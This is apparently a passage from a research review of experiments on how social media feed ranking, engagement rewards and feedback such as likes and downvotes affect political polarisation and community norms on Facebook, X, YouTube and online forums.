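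To check these assumptions, the researchers first showed 432 people lists of ten news articles in random order. Each list was about one event related to gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change. Participants clicked on one article, then said whether they would like or share it on social media. Those on the extreme left said they would about 50% of the time and those on the extreme right about 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

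In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with each click. Half of the lists had neither personalisation nor a reward (λ = 0, η = 0), and half had both at full strength (λ = 1, η = 100). The researchers ran three separate ranking histories for each topic and setting, 24 in all, with about 250 interactions in each. The table gives the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top.

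| Article's position | Same list for all, clicks only | Left users' list, both settings on | Right users' list, both settings on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles ranked highest in the shared list but not in either partisan list. With both settings on, left- and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Centrist participants showed no significant change. The researchers measured audience polarisation as the gap between the average positions of the articles that right- and left-wing users clicked on. It rose on every topic except gender policies.

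Because the experiment changed both settings together, it can't show how much each contributed. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, each setting had an effect on its own, and personalisation had the larger effect. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it would be with 1,534 independent participants, because people who use the same list influence one another's clicks. There were only three histories per topic and setting, too few to compare whole histories. The results still held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

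"Extreme" is a broad label here too. The researchers classified each article by its outlet's rating on a website that rates news outlets, and they counted "left" and "right" as extreme along with "far left" and "far right". Participants also had to choose an article, and their likes and shares were hypothetical. The experiment measured what people clicked on, and a person can read more partisan news without changing their opinions.

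### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-known decision to reward active engagement is Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which Adam Mosseri announced in the January 2018 post described earlier. According to D'Ignazi and colleagues, the update gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, small pages and groups of people who weren't friends. Facebook may also have had a business motive, since Metz reported that user activity had fallen before the update.

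In the model's terms, the first change raises η and the second raises λ. The second comparison is looser because the model groups people by politics, while Facebook grouped them by friendship. Giving more weight to friends makes a feed more one-sided only to the extent that friends share political views. If comments on Facebook resemble replies on X, the update also gave more weight to the kind of engagement that matches people's values least.

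The model and its experiment show that a change like Facebook's update can favour more partisan articles, but not how far it did so on Facebook. Some of the company's critics thought the outcome was clear. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* headlined an investigation, which D'Ignazi and colleagues cite, with the claim that Facebook had tried to make its platform healthier and "It Got Angrier Instead". Frances Haugen, a former employee turned whistleblower, said that year that a platform optimising for likes, reshares and comments would keep prioritising polarising and hateful content. But people had other reasons to be angry in those years, and comparing Facebook before and after the update can't separate its effects from those of the news.

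### The platforms' defence

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that what people do is better evidence of their interests than what they say. People give up time to read a post but nothing to tick a box in a survey, where they may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Economists have usually trusted choices more than stated preferences for such reasons. Platforms also want users to return next month, so they have a reason not to fill feeds with things people hate.

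There is evidence for this view. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X in 2023 in which switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement. Likes and reposts match people's values, and Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall.

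More time on a site doesn't prove that people value what they see, though. People who opened the comments under toxic posts also spent time on them, and some of those people apparently wanted extra pay to read more hateful posts. The defence is weakest for political posts, where participants preferred the chronological selection even though Twitter's ranking kept people on the site longer.

Platforms may also fear losing users if they rank by something else. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this over six months by randomly assigning 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, such as promoting compassionate and curious posts or adding news from reliable outlets. Averaged over the five, the alternatives reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased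 it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's usual ranking therefore did not maximise the time these people spent there.

People with the alternative rankings also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, which supports the platforms' claim that their own rankings give users something they like. But in the Bluesky experiment, one feed demoted toxic posts and people who posted unusually often, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did.

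## Whether feed ranking polarises its users

Twitter's ranking made people feel slightly worse about their political opponents straight after reading a tweet. To find out whether such effects last, several teams since 2020 have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users, waited, and then asked those users and a control group the same questions. Some found no effect on polarisation and others found a small one, but they did not all measure the same kind of polarisation.

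### Three kinds of polarisation

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, define ideological polarisation as a shift in opinions towards the relative extremes on a specific political issue. If the left and right move towards opposite extremes, the distance between their average opinions grows.

Affective polarisation is the gap between warmth towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees.

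Audience polarisation is the distance between what two political groups consume.

Suppose a town has two parties. Opinions on the minimum wage run from 0 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right), and the articles people read run from −2 to 2.

| | Average opinion, left and right | Distance between opinions | Thermometer gap | Distance between articles read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 and 7 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
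| After a campaign full of insults | 3 and 7 | 4 | 55 | 1 |
| After a personalised news feed arrives | 3 and 7 | 4 | 40 | 2.5 |
| After both parties move right | 4 and 8 | 4 | 40 | 1 |

The insults raise only affective polarisation, and the news feed raises only audience polarisation. In the last row, everyone's opinion has changed, but the town is no more polarised than before. A feed can therefore have a political effect that no measure of polarisation detects.

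### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta researchers ran the largest set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the researchers found no significant change in ideological polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

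Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. Users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They also knew less about current events by the end. Again, polarisation did not change significantly.

The third experiment tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common echo chambers were among all adult US users. The median user got 50% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from those on the other side. About one user in five got more than 75% from like-minded sources.

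Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, they then moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed for a randomly chosen half of 23,377 users. This included non-political posts, because even holiday photographs can signal a friend's group.

| Share of what users saw | Usual feed | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
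| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |

Attitudes barely changed. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any outcome. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

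One likely reason is that Facebook users see little political content, which made up about 7% of what the median user saw. If that share held for the people in the experiment, about 18 of the roughly 260 items they saw each day would have been political, and the change would have removed only about four like-minded ones. People also partly compensated for the change by being more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

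In the commentary *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concludes that the experiments show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds. The experiments are strong evidence that making these changes to existing users' feeds for three months had little effect. They can't show how years of using Facebook had already affected those users.

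### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook temporarily changed its ranking around the 2020 election to limit misinformation. In a 2024 letter to *Science* (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*), Bagchi and colleagues argued that these emergency changes overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment. If so, the control group was not using Facebook's normal ranking for part of the experiment.

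Random assignment still makes the experiment a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn, but the result may not hold in other years. The criticism most weakens the finding that people saw more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, because the emergency measures may have left unusually little of it in the ranked feed.

It is less clear that the measures hid an effect on polarisation. To do so, they would have had to remove posts that make people dislike the other side, as well as false posts. Researchers cannot rerun the election with the usual ranking to check. Gauthier and colleagues cite the letter when they warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

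### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube so that they could control its recommendations. In three of their four experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some people got two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed. The videos and the links between them came from the real YouTube.

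Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again straight after. Their answers gave a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments were large enough to detect a change of 0.02 to 0.04 on this scale.

The slanted recommendations affected what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose conservative ones 12 points more often. But opinions hardly moved. The two exceptions were in the third study, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The slanted recommendations had almost no effect on affective polarisation or on trust in the media.

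The slant was weaker than it sounds, because choosing a video from the other side tilted the next recommendations toward that side. Someone choosing at random would pick a video from the starting side 75% of the time on the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53% on the next three. That averages 62%, compared with 50% for balanced recommendations. People made at most four choices, so the observed increases of 6 and 12 points amount to between a quarter and a half of one video per person.

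The surveys did detect a stronger influence, the choice of first video. Moderates started with either a liberal or a conservative video, chosen at random, and the two groups' opinions then differed by two or three times the smallest recommendation effect that the experiments could reliably detect.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants could not choose their videos and watched a sequence that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Across the four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, Liu and colleagues found no substantial polarising effect. They also found no rabbit hole in the real recommendations they collected, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

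An average session lasted 23 minutes. That is long for a persuasion experiment (the median was 101 seconds in a set of comparable studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed), but very short compared with watching YouTube every day. The researchers say their results do not rule out effects from long use or on a small number of susceptible people.

### Moving hostile posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so helpful and harmful changes may cancel out. Facebook users who switched to one saw less incivility but more political content. An alternative is to change only the posts that seem most likely to polarise people.

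In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to find posts on X that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents, and to move them up or down the feed. Stray and colleagues report that moving them down for ten days reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 degrees. The order of a feed can therefore change how people feel about their political opponents, but the experiment does not show how much X's own ranking polarises people, because X does not sort posts by hostility.

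The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended this approach to three platforms and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to apply five rankings, three from a competition among researchers and two they chose themselves.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation compared with usual feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, but not significantly |
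| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | 0.042 SD lower |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Lower, but not significantly |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Lower, but not significantly |
| Add News | Added news from reliable outlets across the political range | 0.044 SD lower |

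Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the reduction is equivalent to about two and a half years of that growth.

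Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. Empathy between the parties and support for political violence did not change significantly, although people became slightly more trusting of others in general. Add News did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes produced the two largest falls in how positively people rated their experience of social media.

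The rankings also differed in their effect on time spent, which the average reported earlier does not show. Diverse Approval reduced time on X, while the other four appeared to increase it.

The reduction in polarisation is fairly weak evidence by itself. It was barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes, which raised the chance of at least one false positive. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants completed the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups. The result is more convincing alongside earlier results of similar size. In an experiment by Levy, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side on Facebook became 0.96 degrees less polarised.

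The effect might also have been larger if the extension had worked on phones. To join, people had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, so the extension could have left up to 70% of it unchanged.

### Ranking for agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours items that get approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Ordinary popularity ranking adds up everyone's approval, so a post can reach the top because one side loves it.

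Diverse Approval did this with a language model, which estimated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post. The post's score was the lower of the two estimates:

$$\text{score}=\min(s_D,\ s_R)$$

Suppose Democrats would rate a post attacking a tax cut 5 and Republicans would rate it 2, while both would rate a post about a flood warning 3. The tax post has the higher total, at 7 to 6, but the flood post has the higher bridging score, at 3 to 2. Diverse Approval accepted only posts with a bridging score of at least 3, so it would reject the tax post.

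Bridging can favour an item that is blunt or takes a side. For example, X uses a version of the method in Community Notes, which adds context written by users to misleading posts. It shows a note when people who tend to disagree with each other rate it as helpful, even if the note is blunt.

The two "Uprank Bridging" rankings used a looser idea. They did not estimate whether both sides would approve of a post. They looked for features of its language that should help people talk across a divide, such as curiosity and personal stories, and a post that only Democrats liked could still score well. The more successful of the two subtracted points for hostile language:

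$$\text{score}=\text{bridging}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{persuasion}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{toxicity}$$

Diverse Approval was therefore the closest match to bridging-based ranking in the strict sense, and it had no significant effect on polarisation. The way it was implemented may explain this, since the researchers did not systematically check whether the language model's estimates matched what Democrats and Republicans valued. Demoting hostile posts may also matter more than promoting agreeable ones, but this is uncertain because the two Uprank Bridging groups did not differ significantly from each other.

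### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most experiments with chronological feeds start with people who already use the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues also studied people who switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between the two. The researchers recruited active US users of each feed, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study.

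Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. The experiment tested the effect of turning the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second. The table shows these effects in standard deviations, measured against people who began on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
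|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

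Turning the algorithm on moved users' political views in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. The group that had it turned off was three times the size of the other, and the estimate for that group is precise enough to rule out an equal shift in the liberal direction, so a small sample does not explain the null result.

The researchers' raw figures make the asymmetry easier to see.

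| | Stayed chronological | Chronological to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people who had previously used the chronological one looked much like those who had used the algorithm all along. People who turned the algorithm off changed little. An effect that outlasts use of the algorithm would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

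HSG's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from the university of one of the researchers, suggests that partisanship stayed the same because political identity changes more slowly than opinions on current issues. But the experiment could also have missed a small effect on polarisation, since the margin of error for turning the algorithm on was roughly 0.035 SD, larger than the 0.027 SD change in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

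Opinions may also have polarised somewhat, since the shift to the right came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

### Follows that outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect persisted because the algorithm changed whom people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists, fewer by news organisations, and slightly more conservative content overall than the chronological feed did. People who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. When people turn the algorithm off, they still follow those accounts, and the chronological feed shows them everything those accounts post.

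Even a few new follows can change a chronological feed a lot. Suppose Nina follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day. The algorithm then shows her a post by an activist who posts 25 times a day, and she follows him. When she goes back to the chronological feed, 25 of the 125 posts she gets each day, or one in five, come from him.

To test this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that people in both groups would have seen at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they were using. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, so any difference had to come from whom people followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who did not switch, and 28% more posts by conservative activists. The two groups did not differ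 in this way before the experiment.

This is good evidence that the algorithm changed whom people follow, though the feed data come from a fairly small group who installed a browser extension. There is less evidence that the new follows caused the change in opinions. People on the algorithmic feed also saw conservative posts from accounts they did not follow, and those posts might have changed their minds directly. The experiment did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would be the clearest test of whether the effect lasts.

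People who chose a chronological feed also tended to be slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than those who kept the default. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect how people respond to an algorithm.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

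| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Chronological order | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | No significant change |
| Liu and colleagues, copy of YouTube | More one-sided recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Almost no effect |
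| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down | 10 days | 2.1 degrees lower |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | 1.5 degrees lower |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm turned on or off | 7 weeks | No significant change |

Duration doesn't explain the differences in results, because the ten-day experiment had the largest effect and two three-month experiments had none. It may still explain why 23 minutes of video had so little effect.

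Differences between platforms probably explain some of it. Political content was about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, but nearly half of what Gauthier and colleagues' participants saw on X, although the two teams classified posts differently. The same change to a ranking would therefore affect many more political posts on X. The political direction of the effect can also vary. In a reaction published in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says that X's algorithm promoted engaging political posts, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. Elsewhere, the same kind of ranking might promote left-wing posts.

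The difference between turning an algorithm on and turning it off could explain why the findings from X and Facebook differ. The 2020 Facebook experiments took existing users off the ranked feed and found no political effect, and Gauthier and colleagues also found none when they did this on X. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced whom people befriended and which pages they followed, three months of chronological order would not undo that influence. This is only a possibility, because nobody has published a matching experiment that turns Facebook's ranking on for people who had not been using it.

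The effect also depends on what the researchers changed in the feed. The two experiments that reduced affective polarisation targeted particular kinds of content, such as hostile posts or reliable news. Switching to chronological order replaces one mixture of posts with another, and reducing like-minded posts removes harmless ones along with hostile ones. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The results suggest that people's feelings about the other side depend more on the hostility of the political posts in their feed than on whether the feed is algorithmic or how many of its sources agree with them.

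### What experiments on individuals miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. Nyhan and colleagues' sample was about one in 10,000 of Facebook's US users. A participant's feed may become calmer, but the friends, politicians and journalists who write the posts still respond to the old ranking.

Changing everyone's feed could have a larger effect because people influence one another. Suppose a new ranking lowers a person's hostility by 1.5 degrees, and each one-degree fall in other people's hostility lowers that person's by another half degree, because their friends post fewer insults. Changing one person's feed produces a fall of 1.5 degrees. If everyone's feed changes, the first fall of 1.5 leads to another of 0.75, then 0.375, and so on, for a total of 3 degrees. More generally, if the direct effect is *d* and others'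 hostility passes on at a rate *s* below 1, the total is

$$d+sd+s^2d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-s}$$

The total would be less than 1.7 degrees if *s* = 0.1, and 7.5 degrees if *s* = 0.8. An experiment on scattered individuals measures *d* but gives no information about *s*.

People who post for an audience may respond to ranking too. If hostile posts bring a politician the most readers, the politician has a reason to write more of them, regardless of which users are in an experiment. Milli and colleagues note that the chronological-feed experiment could not detect whether ranking affects people by changing what others post. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make a platform-wide change more powerful than their results suggest, and cite evidence that less polarised users like and share less polarising content.

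The total effect could also be weaker. Authors might learn to write hostile posts that the software doesn't recognise, or hostile users might move to another site and take their audience with them. To measure the total effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities with few links between them, such as separate towns or countries, and leave it unchanged in similar ones. It would also have to wait long enough for authors to respond.

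### A large effect or a small one

Those who think ranking has a large effect can argue that the experiments start too late and change too little. Most participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and the only experiment that turned an algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it did find a shift in political opinions. A new ranking also leaves people's follows and friendships in place, while leaving a platform removes them. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which giving up Facebook reduced political polarisation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies linked heavier use of digital media to more polarisation, and that the causal studies largely agreed.

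But those studies concern social media or the internet as a whole, and ranking is only one part of either. Someone who quits Facebook also stops arguing about politics with relatives there, and those arguments would happen in a chronological feed too. Much of the other evidence is correlational, and people who already dislike the other side may spend more time reading about politics.

Several findings support the view that feed ranking has only a small effect on polarisation. The thermometer gap in the United States has grown by 0.6 degrees a year, or about 24 degrees in 40 years, and roughly half of that period was over before Facebook existed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which set out to reduce polarisation, reduced it by 1.5 degrees, about a sixteenth of that increase. The Facebook experiments greatly changed what people saw but produced no detectable change in their attitudes. People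 also get political information from television, family and friends, and they seek out like-minded posts when a platform shows them fewer.

This case is convincing for the direct effect of changing one person's feed for a few months, which is probably no more than two or three degrees even when researchers target hostile content. It tells us much less about the total effect of ranking on a society, because the experiments don't change people's past years of use or how everyone else on the platform behaves. If ranking has polarised people a great deal, most of the effect must have come through years of use and the behaviour of other users, and the evidence for either is so far indirect.

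## How feedback and ranking shift a group's norms

Every community has norms, written or unwritten. The descriptive norm is what members commonly do, and the injunctive norm is what they approve of. The two can differ. For example, most people in an office may leave dirty cups in the sink even though nearly everyone disapproves of it.

Norm drift, a lasting and unplanned change, can affect either kind of norm. A burst of anger in election week doesn't count unless it lasts, and a new rule from the moderators doesn't count because it is planned. Counting members is a better way to find out what members commonly do than counting posts, because a few people can write most of a forum's posts.

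### Norm drift and its lookalikes

On an imaginary gardening forum, 10% of the replies on the front page mock someone in January, and 40% do in December. A visitor might conclude that the forum's norms have changed. That is one possible explanation, but there are three others:

- **New members:** people who were already rude have joined, and the old members behave as before.
- **Unrepresentative front page:** members write the same replies as before, but a new ranking puts the mocking ones on top.
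- **Mistaken belief:** members mock each other more because they think the others like it, although most of them privately don't.

The front page looks the same in all four cases. The table shows what a researcher with more access would find in December. In January, 10% of all replies were mocking and 20% of members approved of mockery.

| Explanation | Mocking replies on the front page | Mocking replies among all replies | Mocking replies by January's members | January's members who approve |
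|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm drift | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| New members | 40% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Unrepresentative front page | 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Mistaken belief | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Comparing the front page with a random sample of everything written on the forum shows whether it is representative. If the forum has changed, tracking the people who were there in January can show whether they changed or newcomers brought the change. For example, if January's members write half the replies and still mock in 10% of them, while newcomers mock in 70% of theirs, the share of replies that mock rises from 10% to 40%.

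An anonymous survey can reveal a mistaken belief about a norm by asking members whether they approve of mockery and how many of the others they think approve. *How laws affect the perception of norms*, a study of a lockdown law, uses a similar comparison. If people were perfectly informed, the average of their own views would equal their average estimate of the norm. On the forum, only 20% of members approve, but they might guess that 60% do.

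Mistaken belief is a partial case of norm drift, because members have changed what they do but not what they approve of. They may change back if they find out what the others think. The explanations can also combine, for instance if growing mockery drives polite members away. Even if the survey and the sample both point to norm drift, a researcher has to check later whether the change lasted.

### Learning from likes

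Popularity signals could cause norm drift by rewarding some kinds of post more than others. In the simplest model of reward learning, a person has an expectation *V* of how many likes a certain kind of post will get, and revises it after each post:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(R - V_{\text{old}})$$

*R* is the number of likes the post received, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one result matters. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when a post gets more likes than expected.

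Lena expects 7 likes for a calm post and 4 for an angry one, so she usually writes calm ones. One evening she loses her temper and posts something angry anyway. With α = 0.5, her expectation for angry posts changes like this:

| Angry post | Likes expected | Likes received | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | +8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | +4 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | −4 | 8 |

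After one angry post, she expects more likes for anger than for calm, so she switches to angry posts. The third post disappoints her, but 8 is still more than 7. She has also stopped writing calm posts, so she wouldn't notice if they now got 10 likes.

If the platform's ranking favours hostile posts, as Twitter's did, Lena's angry posts have more chances to collect likes.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn to express outrage in this way. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier to recognise outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were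 generally less political, had tweeted about an airline that removed a passenger by force.

People expressed more outrage after a day on which their outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual. Twice as many likes and shares predicted a 2–3% increase in outrage on their next day of tweeting. The researchers adjusted for how much each person tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much outrage they had expressed in the past week.

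Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect can add up over time and across a network. It may, but in the simple model the effect eventually levels off. If Lena's angry posts always get 12 likes, her expectation rises towards 12 and stops there. People who had been on Twitter longer responded less to recent feedback, which fits this prediction.

The Twitter data can't prove that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. Half the participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. All of them then made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible.

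In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and people chose them more often as they went on, whether they had seen an outraged feed or a calm one. The feed also affected their first choice, before anyone had received a like. People who had seen the outraged feed picked an outraged tweet by odds of nearly five to one, while those who had seen the calm feed picked a neutral one by 1.7 to one. People can therefore learn a norm by watching others as well as from rewards.

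In the second experiment, likes favoured whatever was normal in the feed, and people who had seen the calm feed learned to post more neutral tweets. Reward learning can therefore maintain a calm norm as well as spread an angry one. But the researchers had told participants to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn this way but don't measure how much they care about likes in ordinary life.

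### How often people post

Likes may also affect how often people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, fitted a model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They adapted it from research on how fast rats press a lever for food. In the model, the net reward from a post is

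$$\delta = R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where τ is the time since the person's last post, *C* is the effort of posting, and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward the person has come to expect. Posting again too soon is tiring, so $C/\tau$ is large when τ is small. Waiting too long means missing likes, and that costs more when likes are plentiful. For a given *R*, the two costs add up to the least when

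$$\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$$

so a person whose average reward becomes four times as high should wait half as long between posts.

The model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes made no difference. When a user's estimated average reward was high, the gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter than when it was low. On the forums, the gap was 8% to 18% shorter. In a 25-minute experiment, 176 people posted memes whenever they wanted and received made-up likes. They waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

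Lindström and colleagues modelled when people post, not what they write. Changes in how often people post can still change a forum's tone. If angry posts get more likes and the people who write them post more often as a result, angry posts will make up a larger share of the forum even if nobody becomes angrier.

People post out of habit as well as for likes. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of posting using data from 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. These models also fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Frequent posters, older users and men relied somewhat more on habit.

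If habit affects what people write in the same way as when they post, a norm could outlast the rewards that created it. This is still a guess, because Turner and colleagues modelled only the timing of posts. If it is right, a platform's most active users might take a long time to change after it stopped rewarding outrage.

### When downvotes backfire

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that downvotes tended to encourage the behaviour they were meant to discourage, so a forum may not be able to rely on them to protect its norms. The study analysed 42 million comments and 140 million votes from the comment sections of CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

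The researchers paired commenters who had similar records and had written comments of similar quality, one well received and the other badly received. They found 35,640 such pairs on CNN. A model estimated each comment's quality from its words alone, so that the commenter's reputation would not affect the score. The researchers then compared each commenter's next three comments with the earlier one.

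Commenters whose comments were badly received wrote worse ones afterwards, while those whose comments were well received showed no consistent change. The downvoted commenters also posted 30% more often than before and downvoted other people more in the following week. Commenters who got no votes posted about 15% less often and were the most likely to leave.

The findings on upvoted authors are less clear. Cheng and colleagues' abstract says that positive feedback did not encourage people to write more, but their results section reports that upvoted authors posted 20% more often. If the 20% figure is right, it agrees with Lindström and colleagues' findings on likes, and only the effect of downvotes conflicts with reward learning. Downvoted authors may post more because any reaction is better than silence, or because they come back to argue with their critics. Cheng and colleagues doubt that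 arguments explain everything, because the changes carried over into other threads.

Downvotes could make a forum ruder by changing how much people write. Suppose 20 of a forum's 100 weekly comments are rude and get downvoted, while the other 80 are polite and get no votes. If the rude authors then write 30% more and the polite ones 15% less, there will be 26 rude comments and 68 polite ones. The rude share rises from 20% to 28%, even though no one has become ruder.

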